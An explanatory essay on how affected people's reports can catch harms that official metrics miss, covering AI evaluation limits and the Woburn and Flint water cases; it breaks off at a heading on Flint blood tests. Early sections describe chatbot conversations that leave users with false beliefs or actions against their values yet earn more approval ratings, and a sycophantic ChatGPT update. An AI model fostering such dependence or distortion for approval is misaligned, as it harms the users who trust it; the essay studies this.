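# Affected people as a check on AI systems whose official metrics look fine

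## What official measures can miss and what affected people can see

An official metric is a figure that an institution uses to judge whether something is safe or working. Examples are a water utility's compliance level for lead, a drug's trial outcomes and an AI model's scores on tests run before release. Each figure summarises a sample of taps, patients or prompts. The water, drug or model reaches far more people than the sample did, so a great many people can come to harm while every official figure is in order. The affected people, meaning everyone who bears a system's effects, are sometimes the first to notice. They include people who never chose or used the system, such as a loan applicant rejected by a bank's scoring model, who may never learn that the model exists. Lay evidence is the observations, samples, records or analyses that affected people gather outside the responsible institution.

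Evidence from laypeople has corrected official figures, but it has also been wrong. Knowing what AI companies measure makes both outcomes easier to understand.

### What AI companies measure

An evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks or prompts on which testers score a model, usually before release. The set is small and contains only prompts that somebody thought worth including. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. Some sets are unrepresentative on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company picks test conversations that are likely to draw a bad answer, so the error rates do not carry over to ordinary traffic. Such a test is useful for comparing models, but not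 for estimating how many people get a bad answer.

In an A/B test, the company gives one group of users the new version and another the old, then compares behaviour such as ratings and usage. Testing with real users who have real problems is a large advantage over using a list of prompts. But the company compares only a few signals, averaged over each group, and only for as long as the trial lasts.

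Usage monitoring means running software over a sample of real conversations to look for patterns. Anthropic built a tool for this, Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), because tests before release can find only the problems that testers think to look for. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software then groups similar summaries into clusters, a model writes a title for each cluster, and analysts browse the titles without opening the chats. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so sample size is hardly a constraint. But to protect privacy, Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts, so it can miss a problem confined to a small group. The published analysis also left out business customers, and transcripts don't show what users do after they close the window.

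### How a clean figure and real harm coexist

Averaging is the simplest way for an official metric to hide a problem. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of the time for nearly everyone, but 40% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of its users. The overall failure rate rises only from 1% to about 1.4%. In an evaluation of a thousand prompts drawn in proportion, about ten would come from that group, and four of those would fail, alongside about ten failures from everyone else. Nobody would notice the pattern unless they had already thought to look at that group separately. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) warn in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that averaging a drug's side effect over all patients can likewise mask large differences by age, sex or other illness.

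*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a chat leaves the user with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions at odds with their own values. This risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. Because software made up about 40% of all conversations, a single overall rate would understate the risk for people seeking help with relationships and lifestyle.

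A figure can also be clean because the harm is not among the things measured. Until October 2025 OpenAI's baseline safety tests covered suicide and self-harm, and only then did the company add emotional reliance on the chatbot and other mental health emergencies. A model could pass the whole baseline and still encourage an unhealthy attachment. When OpenAI did write a test for emotional reliance, the version of GPT-5 already in use gave acceptable answers 50% of the time, and its replacement 97%. (The test was hard by design, so 50% is not an everyday rate.)

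A metric can even improve while users' welfare declines. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. An A/B test that counted thumbs-up ratings would therefore score a change that led to more of these conversations as an improvement. The finding covers only users who chose to leave feedback, and it concerns potential more than proven harm, but it gives reason to doubt that approval is a good measure of welfare.

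Official measures can also miss problems because tests differ from actual use. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system. After release, users found it labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Twitter said it had tested its automatic photo-cropping for bias before adopting it, but users still caught it cropping out Black faces in favour of white ones, because they were posting kinds of pictures that the team had not anticipated. For general-purpose chatbots, the gap between testing and use never closes completely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test them all.

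Finally, the harm may be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose testers run 10,000 trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any lower rate would produce a run with no failures more than 5% of the time, so the testers cannot exclude it with the usual 95% confidence. More generally, after n trials with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

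Zero failures in 10,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate of 0.03%. Sharma and colleagues cite over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 0.03% of 800 million is 240,000 people. By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), which would raise the figure to 360,000. These are upper limits, and the true number might be zero. But the calculation treats each person as a single trial, and someone who talks to a chatbot every evening faces the risk many times. It also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and the captioning team could have made the same assumption about its own tests.

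Even a correct upper limit on risk can be too high to be reassuring. Hammad and colleagues imagine a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months with no case of liver failure. That is 3,000 patient-years, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally affects 1 person in 100,000 a year, the trial has ruled out only a risk more than a hundred times the normal one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, therefore recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harm, how thorough the methods for detecting it were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

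AI developers can do somewhat better than the rule of three. Jones and colleagues sample many answers to the same prompt and estimate the probability of a bad one, instead of recording a single pass or fail. They then use the riskiest prompts in a small set to forecast the riskiest in a much larger one. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This method helps with the problem of scale, but it still requires test prompts that resemble real ones and, more importantly, a behaviour that someone has already identified.

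### What affected people know

Affected people are often the ones who identify a behaviour that official measures miss. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that individual reports are good at surfacing "unknown unknowns", faults that nobody had thought to test for. Their leading example is the ChatGPT update of April 2025, which users complained about after OpenAI's own evaluations had shown no cause for alarm.

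A regular user may spend months with a system and remember how it behaved before, while a test conversation is over in minutes. Shen and colleagues point out that auditors may also lack the cultural background to recognise a harmful output or know where to look for one. The Twitter case began when a man posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, whose face the video service Zoom had failed to recognise, and saw Twitter crop the picture to show only him. Other users then ran a crude experiment by posting their own images, some of which supported the suspicion that the cropping was biased and some of which counted against it.

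Affected people also know what happened after a conversation ended. Sharma and colleagues found some evidence of consequences in the transcripts, such as users who sent a message written by Claude and came back to say they regretted it. They detected such actions, which conflicted with the user's own values, in 0.018% of conversations. They treat that figure as a probable minimum, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no particular reason to go back and tell it. A spouse or parent might know about these cases, but the company would not learn of them from transcripts.

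### Why their reports can mislead

In an adverse event report, someone reports that harm followed the use of a product, without proof that the product caused it. Medicine has collected such reports for decades, and specialists are wary of them for reasons that apply to AI almost unchanged.

People choose whether to report problems, and those who do may be angrier, sicker, better connected or more online than those who stay silent. Dai and colleagues observe that one person's bad experience does not by itself imply a fault in the system, and that complaints on social media mainly reveal the sorts of problem that go viral. Confusing, boring or embarrassing harms do not go viral.

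Reports also don't show how many people were exposed, and without that number nobody can turn a count into a rate. Suppose 500 people report that a chatbot gave them dangerous advice. That would be a scandal if the chatbot had ten thousand users, but with a billion users it may be less than chance would produce. Even when the number of users is known, the share of harmed people who file a report usually isn't. If one in a hundred files, 500 reports stand for 50,000 harmed people; if half do, they stand for 1,000. The share also differs between groups and changes over time in ways that are hard to correct for. A study of 62 drugs, cited by Hammad and colleagues, found that most showed no sign of the pattern specialists once expected, in which reports about a new drug climb for two years and then decline.

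It is even harder for affected people to identify the cause of a harm. If someone takes a painkiller for chest pain and then has a heart attack, the painkiller can seem to be the cause, even though the pain was an early symptom of the attack. Severe depression leads to both antidepressant prescriptions and suicidal thoughts, so the two appear together whether or not the drug contributes. The same problem could easily arise with a lonely person who spends more and more time with a chatbot. Expecting harm can also produce real and sometimes diagnosable symptoms, which is known as the nocebo effect. Similarly, a user who has read that a model got worse may well start finding it worse.

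Some reports are also mistaken or strategic. Press coverage and lawsuits can increase the number of reports about a drug even when the drug hasn't changed. Shen and colleagues describe small-business owners who jointly investigated whether the review site Yelp was biased against firms that did not buy its advertising. The owners' financial stake in the answer led them to gather evidence, but it is also a reason to check that evidence. Dai and colleagues note that in the ChatGPT episode, some users used contrived prompts to provoke absurd replies. This proves that the model could produce such replies, but not that it did so for people with ordinary requests.

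### False alarms and missed harm

Anyone who receives such reports can accept a false alarm, which is a warning about a harm the product did not cause, or miss a real harm by dismissing it or never detecting it. Unless the evidence improves, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms is harder when cases are rare. To explain why conversations about psychosis or suicide are difficult to detect, OpenAI compares them to a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a million people took a test that catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy, it would flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and about 10,000 who are not. A company that ignored every flag would be correct in 99% of the flagged cases, but it would leave all 99 sick people without help.

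Drug-safety staff deal with this partly by starting with broad search terms, accepting many false alarms, and narrowing the definition once they know what they are looking for. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a checklist for deciding whether a drug on the market caused a patient's liver injury. Only a quarter of the cases it attributes to the drug are genuine, but it is right about every case it rules out, so it is useful for screening cases but not for confirming them. Lay reports probably deserve similar treatment, since they are often a good reason to investigate even though they are weak grounds for a conclusion.

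How many false alarms to tolerate depends on more than statistics, because false alarms and missed harms affect different people. The company or agency bears much of the burden of a false alarm, in staff time, withdrawn products and damage to its reputation, while missed harm falls on the affected people. An institution that sets its own threshold may therefore be tempted to avoid false alarms even if it misses more harm. Too much caution also hurts people, including patients who go without a useful drug.

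Four health disputes come first because their records are long enough to show what happened to lay evidence. They involve the families in Woburn, Massachusetts, whose work the sociologist Phil Brown called popular epidemiology; the residents of Flint, Michigan; the patients who reanalysed the PACE trial; and the women who reported injuries from the Essure device. Three AI cases follow, on the ChatGPT update of April 2025, chatbot-related delusions and complaints about Claude's quality. The discussion then turns to three attempts to make such reports count routinely, through a statistical test, reporting laws and outside monitoring.

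## Woburn, Massachusetts: families who traced a leukaemia cluster

Woburn is a town of about 35,000 people north-west of Boston, where tanneries and chemical works operated for more than a century. In the early 1970s, three-year-old Jimmy Anderson fell ill with leukaemia there. His family soon learned from neighbours about two more cases a few blocks away, according to the National Association of Chronic Disease Directors' *Reducing Environmental and Occupational Cancer Risks Toolkit*. His mother, Anne Anderson, came to suspect the tap water, which people in the east of the town disliked for its smell, taste and colour. She asked state officials to test it, but they would not do so for a single resident, according to the sociologist Phil Brown's *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992).

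In May 1979 the state closed two of the town's eight wells, known as G and H, after tests found trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent, at 267 parts per billion, along with smaller amounts of other chemicals. The wells had mainly supplied the east of Woburn since 1964. No earlier measurements exist, so nobody knows how long the solvents had been in the water or at what concentrations.

### A count that no agency had made

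That summer a resident wrote to the CDC, the federal public health agency, to ask whether Woburn had too much cancer. The agency could not give a clear answer. Massachusetts had figures for cancer deaths but not for new cases, so a child living with leukaemia did not appear in the official statistics.

Anderson and her pastor, Bruce Young, made their own count. They appealed through the local newspaper for families to come forward and mapped the cases with Jimmy's doctor, John Truman. In October 1979 Young told the mayor and the press about ten cases in one part of town over fifteen years. According to CDC's *Cancer in Woburn, Massachusetts* (1981), Truman told the CDC in December that six of his patients since 1972 came from a six-block area.

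The state health department and the CDC then jointly investigated, and Parker and Rosen (1981) confirmed in *Woburn Cancer Incidence and Environmental Hazards 1969–1978* that the families had found a real excess. Twelve Woburn children developed leukaemia between 1969 and 1979, compared with 5.3 expected from national rates. Six of them lived in or on the edge of one census tract in the east, where 0.8 cases were expected. The rest of the town had six cases, not unusually more than the expected 4.5.

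If 0.8 cases are expected, the probability of six or more is about 2 in 10,000. That small probability doesn't rule out chance, since people noticed this neighbourhood because of its cases. Among 10,000 neighbourhoods of the same size, chance alone would produce about two such clusters, and the residents of those neighbourhoods would be the ones to contact the CDC.

To look for a cause, interviewers questioned the parents of the twelve children and of 24 healthy children of the same age and sex, and found nothing that distinguished the two groups. But half of the healthy children lived near a sick child and would have drunk much the same water, so those comparisons could reveal little about the wells. Parker and Rosen concluded that the findings "neither supported nor refuted" a link with the water.

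They also proposed checking whether childhood leukaemia had risen in east Woburn only after the wells opened in 1964, which would favour the families' theory. The death figures the department published that November gave the theory little support. Childhood leukaemia deaths in Woburn had begun to rise between 1959 and 1963, before the wells opened, and up to 1968 they were not unusually concentrated in any part of town.

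### The Harvard survey

By now residents had formed a group, For a Cleaner Environment, and found allies among biostatisticians at the Harvard School of Public Health. Earlier investigators had no estimate of how much of the contaminated water each person drank. State engineers had since modelled the flow through the town's pipes to estimate how much of each zone's water came from wells G and H each month. In *An Analysis of Contaminated Well Water and Health Effects in Woburn*, Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986) used this model to give each child an exposure score. For each year the child lived in Woburn, they took the share of the household's water that came from the two wells, and then added up the shares. They started with the mother's home in the year the pregnancy ended. Two years in a house that drew half its water from the wells would give a score of 1.

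The researchers got the leukaemia cases from hospital and state records. They needed a survey to find miscarriages, birth defects and childhood illnesses, but they had little money. About 235 volunteers carried it out by telephone between April and September 1982, reaching 3,257 households.

Children with any exposure to the wells had about three times the leukaemia rate of children with none. The researchers also found associations with stillbirths and deaths around birth after 1970, two groups of birth defects, and kidney and respiratory disorders. They estimated that the water accounted for only about half of the excess leukaemia.

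While the survey was under way, six families sued two companies, W.R. Grace and Beatrice Foods, for contaminating the wells, as the journalist Dan Kennedy recounts in *Death and justice*. The case ended in an $8 million settlement before a jury had considered whether the water caused the illnesses. The web forum Cafe Utne (1999) described the families as having traced the cluster to industrial carcinogens, but no one had proved that these caused the illnesses.

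### The statisticians' objections

The journal printed five commentaries alongside the Harvard article. In the harshest, *Comment*, the Harvard epidemiologist Brian MacMahon (1986) asked why the researchers had accepted interviewers from the families of children with leukaemia, some of whom were suing over the water. Six of the 235 volunteer interviewers came from those families. Leaving out their interviews barely changed the results, but MacMahon thought this unsurprising with so many interviewers, and noted that members of the residents' group had also helped to train the other interviewers.

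Respondents' memories were probably a bigger problem. A mother in east Woburn knew about the wells and had more reason than a mother in the west to remember her child's every ailment or connect it with the water. The Harvard team sought medical records for 96 reported disorders, obtained 66, and found that 62 of them confirmed the report. This suggests that few of the reported illnesses were invented, but it doesn't show how many were forgotten, because nobody checked the families who reported nothing. Shanna Swan and James Robins, who wrote another of the commentaries, cited a survey near a hazardous waste site in California in which two-thirds of the miscarriages and low birth weights reported in the exposed area were errors, compared with none in the comparison area.

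Recall could not have distorted the leukaemia result, because the diagnoses came from records. Its weakness was that everyone already knew the cases were concentrated in the east. Walter Rogan compared the analysis to painting a target around bullet holes, since exposure to the east Woburn post office would also have shown an association with leukaemia. Swan and Robins wanted the researchers to test whether the water predicted leukaemia after allowing for residence in the east. They thought it quite possible that neither the water nor residence would then show a clear association, because the children who had lived longest in the east had generally also received the most water from the wells.

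The result was also fragile. Ross Prentice counted nine exposed and eight unexposed children in the main test. Omitting one of them raised the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong (the p-value) from 0.06 to 0.42.

MacMahon's strongest point was that the exposure score predicted leukaemia slightly worse than a crude yes-or-no measure of exposure. If the water caused the disease, a careful measure of how much each child received should have predicted it better. MacMahon calculated that a typical exposed child had twice the normal risk based on the score, but three times the normal risk based on the crude comparison. Lagakos and colleagues had acknowledged that there were too few cases to tell which measure fitted better. This was fair, but it meant their elaborate model added little to what the map already showed.

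Some of the findings on birth defects look wrong. The category of eye and ear defects included crossed eyes, and 14 of the category's 18 cases were not birth defects under the standard international classification. A later state study found that birth defect rates in Woburn were generally no different from those in twelve surrounding communities.

Swan and Robins also calculated that a worker degreasing metal at the legal exposure limit would absorb about a thousand times as much trichloroethylene as a resident drinking three litres of well water a day, yet studies of such workers had not found high leukaemia rates. They said this comparison might not be conclusive, because the workers were adults, a fetus could be far more sensitive, and the wells might have been dirtier before 1979. They attributed many of the survey's faults to lack of money, and added that industry had spent heavily on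 criticising such studies when it could have paid for better ones.

None of the commentators thought the survey had proved a cause, but they differed over how convincing it was. Prentice called the leukaemia evidence "suggestive, but not strong", and Rogan considered the study one of the few reasonably convincing ones of its kind. A workgroup at the Environmental Protection Agency was more sceptical in June 1988. According to a summary hosted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, the workgroup judged that the excess of leukaemia might be real but that its link to the water was tenuous, and that the evidence could neither establish nor refute a causal connection.

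### The state's second study

By 1986 the number of cases had reached 21, and the later ones were scattered across the town. The health department began a new study of all 21. It compared each child with two healthy Woburn children of the same age, sex and race, drawn at random from school records, and used an improved model of the water system. It also analysed exposure before conception, during pregnancy and after birth separately.

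The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) gives its results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of exposure among sick children with the odds among healthy ones. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| When the family received water from the wells | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before conception | 2.61 | 0.47 to 14.37 |
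| During pregnancy | 8.33 | 0.73 to 94.67 |
| Birth to diagnosis | 1.18 | 0.28 to 5.05 |
| Whole period | 2.39 | 0.54 to 10.59 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these ratios is statistically significant. The interval for pregnancy runs from a slight protective effect to a 95-fold increase because the study was tiny. But when the investigators divided mothers into those who received none, less or more of the well water during pregnancy, the risk to the child rose with the amount, and the trend was significant at the 5% level. They found no such trend for the other periods.

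The study tested several periods, so one significant trend could be luck. The trend counts for somewhat more because, eleven years earlier, Swan and Robins had named the fetus as likely to be vulnerable. But the same data produced a significant odds ratio of 10 for breast-feeding, which the department could not explain. Anyone who takes the pregnancy result at face value has to explain why the breast-feeding result should be treated differently. Outside reviewers thought the draft conclusions might be too strong for so few cases, according to the department's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study Information Booklet* (1997), and the department took their comments into account in the final version.

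The second study included the twelve children who had prompted the first, so it was not an independent replication. That would need another town with similar contamination and enough cases to analyse.

### Brown's explanation of the resistance

Brown defines popular epidemiology as a process in which laypeople gather data and direct the knowledge and resources of experts to understand a disease, treat and prevent it, and remove the contaminants responsible. In his account, it starts when residents notice both illness and pollution and suspect a connection. They compare notes, question officials and scientists, and form an organisation. Government agencies respond to the pressure with a study, which usually finds no link. The residents then bring in their own experts, go to court, and press officials to corroborate their findings. Woburn fits this sequence closely, as expected, since Brown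 derived it largely from Woburn. Towns where suspicion ended after one call to the health department would never have reached the later stages.

Brown attributes professional resistance to different standards of evidence, especially a preference for avoiding false alarms over avoiding missed harm. The conventional 5% threshold builds in this preference. In a neighbourhood like the one in east Woburn, where 0.8 cases are expected, chance alone would produce three or more cases just under 5% of the time, so that many would be statistically significant. If a contaminant doubled the risk, three or more cases would still appear only about 22% of the time, so the test would miss the harm in nearly four out of five such neighbourhoods. A scientist who follows the convention meets professional standards even when residents go on drinking contaminated water.

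The epidemiologists Swan and Robins made the same complaint about their own field. They wrote that their colleagues often treat an association as non-causal merely because it falls short of the usual criteria for causation, and that public health would be better served by presuming that such associations are causal until further evidence showed the risk to be trivial.

This explains the handling of the water better than the handling of the leukaemia count. The agencies confirmed the excess of leukaemia about fifteen months after Young announced it, so they were not stonewalling. Several of the later objections also had nothing to do with thresholds. For example, classing crossed eyes as a birth defect is a mistake whichever kind of error one would rather avoid.

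### How often such suspicions prove right

Officials also had reason to doubt Truman's report. From 1961 to 1982, the CDC investigated 108 reported cancer clusters and found no clear cause for any of them.

Later investigations had only slightly better results. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the publicly available reports of state and federal investigations into suspected community clusters between 1990 and 2011. It found 428 investigations covering 567 cancers or groups of cancers. Investigators confirmed an excess in 72 (13%). They reported some link to a suspected exposure in three, and identified a clear cause in only one of these, a cluster of cancers of the lung lining around Charleston, South Carolina. Twelve of its 19 patients had worked at a naval shipyard, and asbestos was already a known danger of such work. The other two clusters were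 in Woburn and Toms River, New Jersey. The evidence in Toms River concerned leukaemia in girls but not in boys.

These figures may overstate how often the public's suspicions are right, because health agencies receive perhaps one or two thousand inquiries about disease clusters a year and settle most of them without a formal investigation. But about half of the suspicions that Goodman and colleagues counted were about cancer in general, which is common and has many causes. Six children with the same rare disease in six blocks were much stronger grounds for suspicion, and 13% would have been too low an estimate for Woburn.

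How often investigators find causes is harder to interpret. Most clusters involve a handful of patients and poor records of exposure, and a method that misses a doubling of risk four times out of five will miss many real causes. An unexplained cluster may therefore be a false alarm or a harm too small for the method to detect, and it is impossible to tell from the review how many there are of each. In a letter, *To the Editor*, health officials disputed the review's conclusions on other grounds. They argued that investigations are worthwhile even when they find no cause, because they inform residents about local cancer patterns, screening and other risks. One of these officials had helped to write up the Woburn follow-up study.

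The Woburn families were right about the number of cases, and officials could not have discovered it from the records they kept. The families may well have been right about the water too, at least for exposure in pregnancy, but the evidence is too weak to be confident. Woburn had no new cases from the middle of 1986 until early 1994, which would be expected whether the wells caused the cluster or it arose by chance. The state did not need to settle the cause to protect the town, since it had closed the wells on the basis of chemical tests alone, five months before Young announced his count. By 1984 a new state cancer registry was recording the kind of cases that Anderson and Young had to find through a newspaper.

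## Flint, Michigan: residents' water samples against the official lead figure

In Woburn, no agency had counted the sick children, so there was no official count to compare with the families' own. Flint, a poor industrial city of about 100,000 people, had an official figure for lead in its tap water, and in the summer of 2015 it was within the federal limit. Residents took their own samples and got a figure more than twice as high.

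Michigan had put Flint under an emergency manager, an appointee who could overrule the elected council. For decades the city had bought treated Lake Huron water from Detroit. On 25 April 2014 it switched to the Flint River while it waited for a new pipeline. The switch was meant to save roughly $5 million over two years (Langkjær-Bain, 2017, *The murky tale of Flint's deceptive water data*). Detroit's water contained orthophosphate, a chemical that builds up a protective layer inside lead pipes. The river water was more corrosive and Flint added no such chemical, so the layer began to break down. A task force appointed by the governor blamed the state's agencies and emergency managers more than the city (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016, *Final Report*).

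### How the lead figure is calculated

The Lead and Copper Rule, a 1991 federal regulation, sets a threshold for a single figure for the whole water system, the 90th percentile of a set of tap samples. It does not limit the lead in any one home's water. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control of Lead and Copper* (1996), a water utility lists its results from lowest to highest, multiplies the number of samples by 0.9, and reads off the result at that position. If that result is above 15 micrograms per litre, or 15 parts per billion (ppb), the utility has exceeded the "action level" and must warn the public and treat the water against corrosion. If treatment fails, the utility must start replacing lead pipes.

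A tenth of the samples can contain any amount of lead without affecting the figure, so the choice of homes matters a great deal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Monitoring requirements for lead and copper in tap water* (2007) required utilities to sample homes at high risk of lead contamination, which were those with lead pipes, fairly recent lead solder or a lead service line (the pipe that joins a house to the water main). Half the samples had to come from homes with lead service lines, if the utility could find enough of them. The water had to stand in the pipes for at least six hours before someone filled a one-litre bottle from the cold kitchen or bathroom tap, without running it first. The utility had to sample the same homes in each round. A system serving more than 100,000 people needed 100 samples, and one serving between 10,001 and 100,000 needed 60.

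Suppose a town tests 20 homes. Fifteen have 5 ppb or less, and the other five have 9, 12, 18, 40 and 100 ppb. Since 0.9 × 20 is 18, the figure is the eighteenth result counting up from the lowest, which is 18 ppb, and the town must act. If the town drops the two highest results, 18 remain. The position is then 16.2, or roughly the sixteenth, and the figure falls to 9 ppb although the water is the same. The town could instead keep all 20 samples and add ten from homes without lead pipes, each with 5 ppb or less. The figure would then be the twenty-seventh of 30 results, 12 ppb, which is also within the limit. None of these figures would change if the worst home had 10,000 ppb instead of 100.

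### How Flint's figure fell from 19 to 12

Between January and June 2015, Flint collected 71 samples, and their 90th percentile was almost 19 ppb. The state environment department, which enforces the federal rule in Michigan, told the city to leave out two of them, at 104 and 20 ppb. The 90th percentile of the other 69 was 12 ppb. With 71 samples, the 90th percentile is roughly the eighth-highest result, and leaving out the two higher samples moved it to the result that had been tenth-highest.

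Both exclusions had some basis in the rule. The 104 ppb sample came from the home of LeeAnne Walters, a resident who had a water filter, and utilities may not sample taps fitted with devices that remove contaminants like lead. The 20 ppb sample came from a business, while the rule called for homes. A state may invalidate a sample from a site that fails the selection criteria. The city did not have to replace the two samples, because officials had decided that Flint's population had dropped below 100,000 and that 60 samples were enough.

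But a filter should reduce lead, so a very high reading from a house with one is, if anything, more alarming. Officials also examined these two samples much more closely than the rest. Barry Nussbaum, a former chief statistician of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), told Langkjær-Bain that there may have been "inliers" as well, meaning unsuitable samples that nobody questioned because their results looked normal. The city could not have ruled this out. According to Michigan Public's *After ignoring and trying to discredit people in Flint*, it kept its records of lead service lines on index cards, some a century old.

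More details come from a court brief that residents and campaign groups filed against the city and state in March 2016. It is one side's case, though it relies largely on the authorities' own documents. Of the 324 sites that Flint had used for lead monitoring since 1992, the city could confirm a lead service line at only six. City staff had asked for samples on Twitter and from employees' own homes. They went back to just 14 of the 100 homes from the previous round, and all 14 had been below 15 ppb the first time. Five days before the deadline, the department warned the city that its results so far were over the limit and said it hoped for more samples. The city then collected fifteen more, all of them below 15 ppb. (The brief gives the final figure as 11 ppb, not 12.)

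If the brief's count is right, it took both the late samples and the exclusions to bring the share of samples above 15 ppb below 10%. A 90th percentile near 19 ppb means that at least eight of the 71 samples were above 15 ppb, and none of those eight was among the late fifteen. If the city had excluded two samples but collected no late ones, at least six of 54 would have been above 15 ppb, or 11%. If it had collected the late ones but excluded none, the share would have been at least eight of 71, also 11%.

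The city's instructions and sample bottles probably lowered the results further. The city told residents to run the tap for five minutes before the six-hour wait, which flushes out water that has been sitting in contact with lead. The bottles had such narrow necks that residents had to fill them slowly, and a slow flow dislodges fewer particles from the pipes. It is uncertain how much difference this made in Flint. In a 2013 comparison in Chicago, samples taken after flushing had less lead at most sites, but the difference was not statistically significant. New York's schools, however, found nine times as many taps above the limit when they retested without flushing the night before.

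Langkjær-Bain quotes the task force as calling these practices "possibly technically permissible" but not designed to detect health risks. The Guardian found 33 American cities using methods that might lower their lead results. EPA's *Final LCRI Fact Sheet Tap Monitoring Protocol* (2024) describes a revised rule that bans flushing before the wait and specifies wide-mouthed bottles. At homes with lead service lines, utilities must also test the fifth litre from the tap, which is more likely than the first to have been standing in the service line.

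### LeeAnne Walters and the 300 kits

Walters, a mother of four, had noticed that her tap water was orange. Her family's hair was falling out, her young sons had rashes, and one of them had stopped growing. When a city employee tested her water, one sample had 104 ppb of lead and another 397. Officials told her to stop drinking it but blamed the pipes in her home, although they were plastic.

She started reading about water treatment. In March 2015 she discovered that Flint was not treating the river water against corrosion, and she told the EPA. The state department first assured the EPA that the city was. When the EPA asked what kind of treatment the city used, the department admitted there was none.

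Two specialists took her seriously. Miguel Del Toral of the EPA had her water tested and described his concerns in a June 2015 report. Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, had spent years investigating lead in the water of Washington, DC. Samples taken at her home that April contained between 217 and 13,200 ppb of lead, and the worst would have qualified as hazardous waste. But the readings came from one house, so the department could keep treating it as an isolated case until somebody tested the rest of the city.

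*Evaluating Water Lead Levels During the Flint Water Crisis*, by Pieper, Martin and colleagues, describes how residents and Virginia Tech sampled tap water for lead in August 2015. Walters, a co-author, led a team of residents who handed out 300 kits at community sites and delivered them to people without transport. Each kit had instructions and three bottles. After at least six hours without using the water, the householder filled a one-litre bottle at normal flow, ran the tap for 45 seconds and filled a second bottle, then ran it for two more minutes and filled a third. The residents expected officials to accuse them of tampering, so they had each householder seal and sign the kit.

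Residents returned 277 kits by this account and 271 by Langkjær-Bain's, and 268 gave valid samples. The 90th percentile for lead in the first bottles was 26.8 ppb. Half the homes had 3.5 ppb or less, but 17% were over 15 ppb. Running the tap brought the 90th percentile down to 11.3 ppb after the first flush and 6.6 ppb after the second. But in 13% of homes the second bottle had more lead than the first, and one second bottle had 1,051 ppb, presumably because the flow shook loose a piece of leaded rust.

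The homes sampled belonged to volunteers, and the researchers did not know which had lead pipes. A database compiled later showed that only 12% had a known lead service line, while the rule called for 50%. Pieper and colleagues therefore resampled the results so that half the homes in each new set had a lead service line, and the 90th percentile rose to 31.7 ppb on average. They consider 26.8 ppb the lower bound of what a proper official test would have found.

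That is right about the pipes, but volunteering may have biased the results the other way. People with rusty water had more reason to volunteer, and in these samples the water with more iron also tended to have more lead. Nobody knows how large this effect was. It would have had to be large to explain the result, because 17% is well above the permitted 10%, and with 268 samples chance alone would move that share by only four or five percentage points either way. The best reason to think that volunteering does not explain the result is that the city's own set of 71 samples had also been over the limit.

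### What officials said and what they stood to lose

When Del Toral's report became public, a spokesman for the state department called it the work of a "rogue employee" and advised residents to "relax". In September the department also questioned Virginia Tech's results. "I don't know how they're getting the results they're getting," said Brad Wurfel, the department's spokesman, adding that they did not match other monitoring in the area. The results did differ, but the department knew how the official figure had come down to 12.

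Jim Sygo, who later took over the department's water division, defended the exclusion of the two samples by saying the department had followed the regulations. That was arguable, but the failure to treat the water was much harder to defend. The department had told Flint it could spend about a year testing the river water before choosing a treatment. Yet the federal rule required systems with effective corrosion treatment to maintain it, and Flint had received such treatment through Detroit for years. The task force concluded that the department had misinterpreted the rule.

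If the lead figure had exceeded 15 ppb, the city would have had to warn everyone, start treatment and perhaps replace pipes. A figure that high would also have shown that the department's advice was mistaken and strengthened the case for returning to Detroit's water, which officials said Flint could not afford. The city council had voted in March 2015 to stop using the river, but the emergency manager refused, insisting that the water was safe.

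The department already had an alarming result of its own and found grounds to remove it. Brown's account of professional resistance, in which scientists demand strong evidence because they fear a false alarm, therefore explains little of this. The task force wrote that the state's environment and health departments had "stubbornly worked to discredit and dismiss" people who raised the problem. According to Michigan Public's *Flint task force member, former state health chief weighs in on report* (2016), it singled out the environment department for "intransigence and belligerence".

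### The blood tests and the return to Detroit's water

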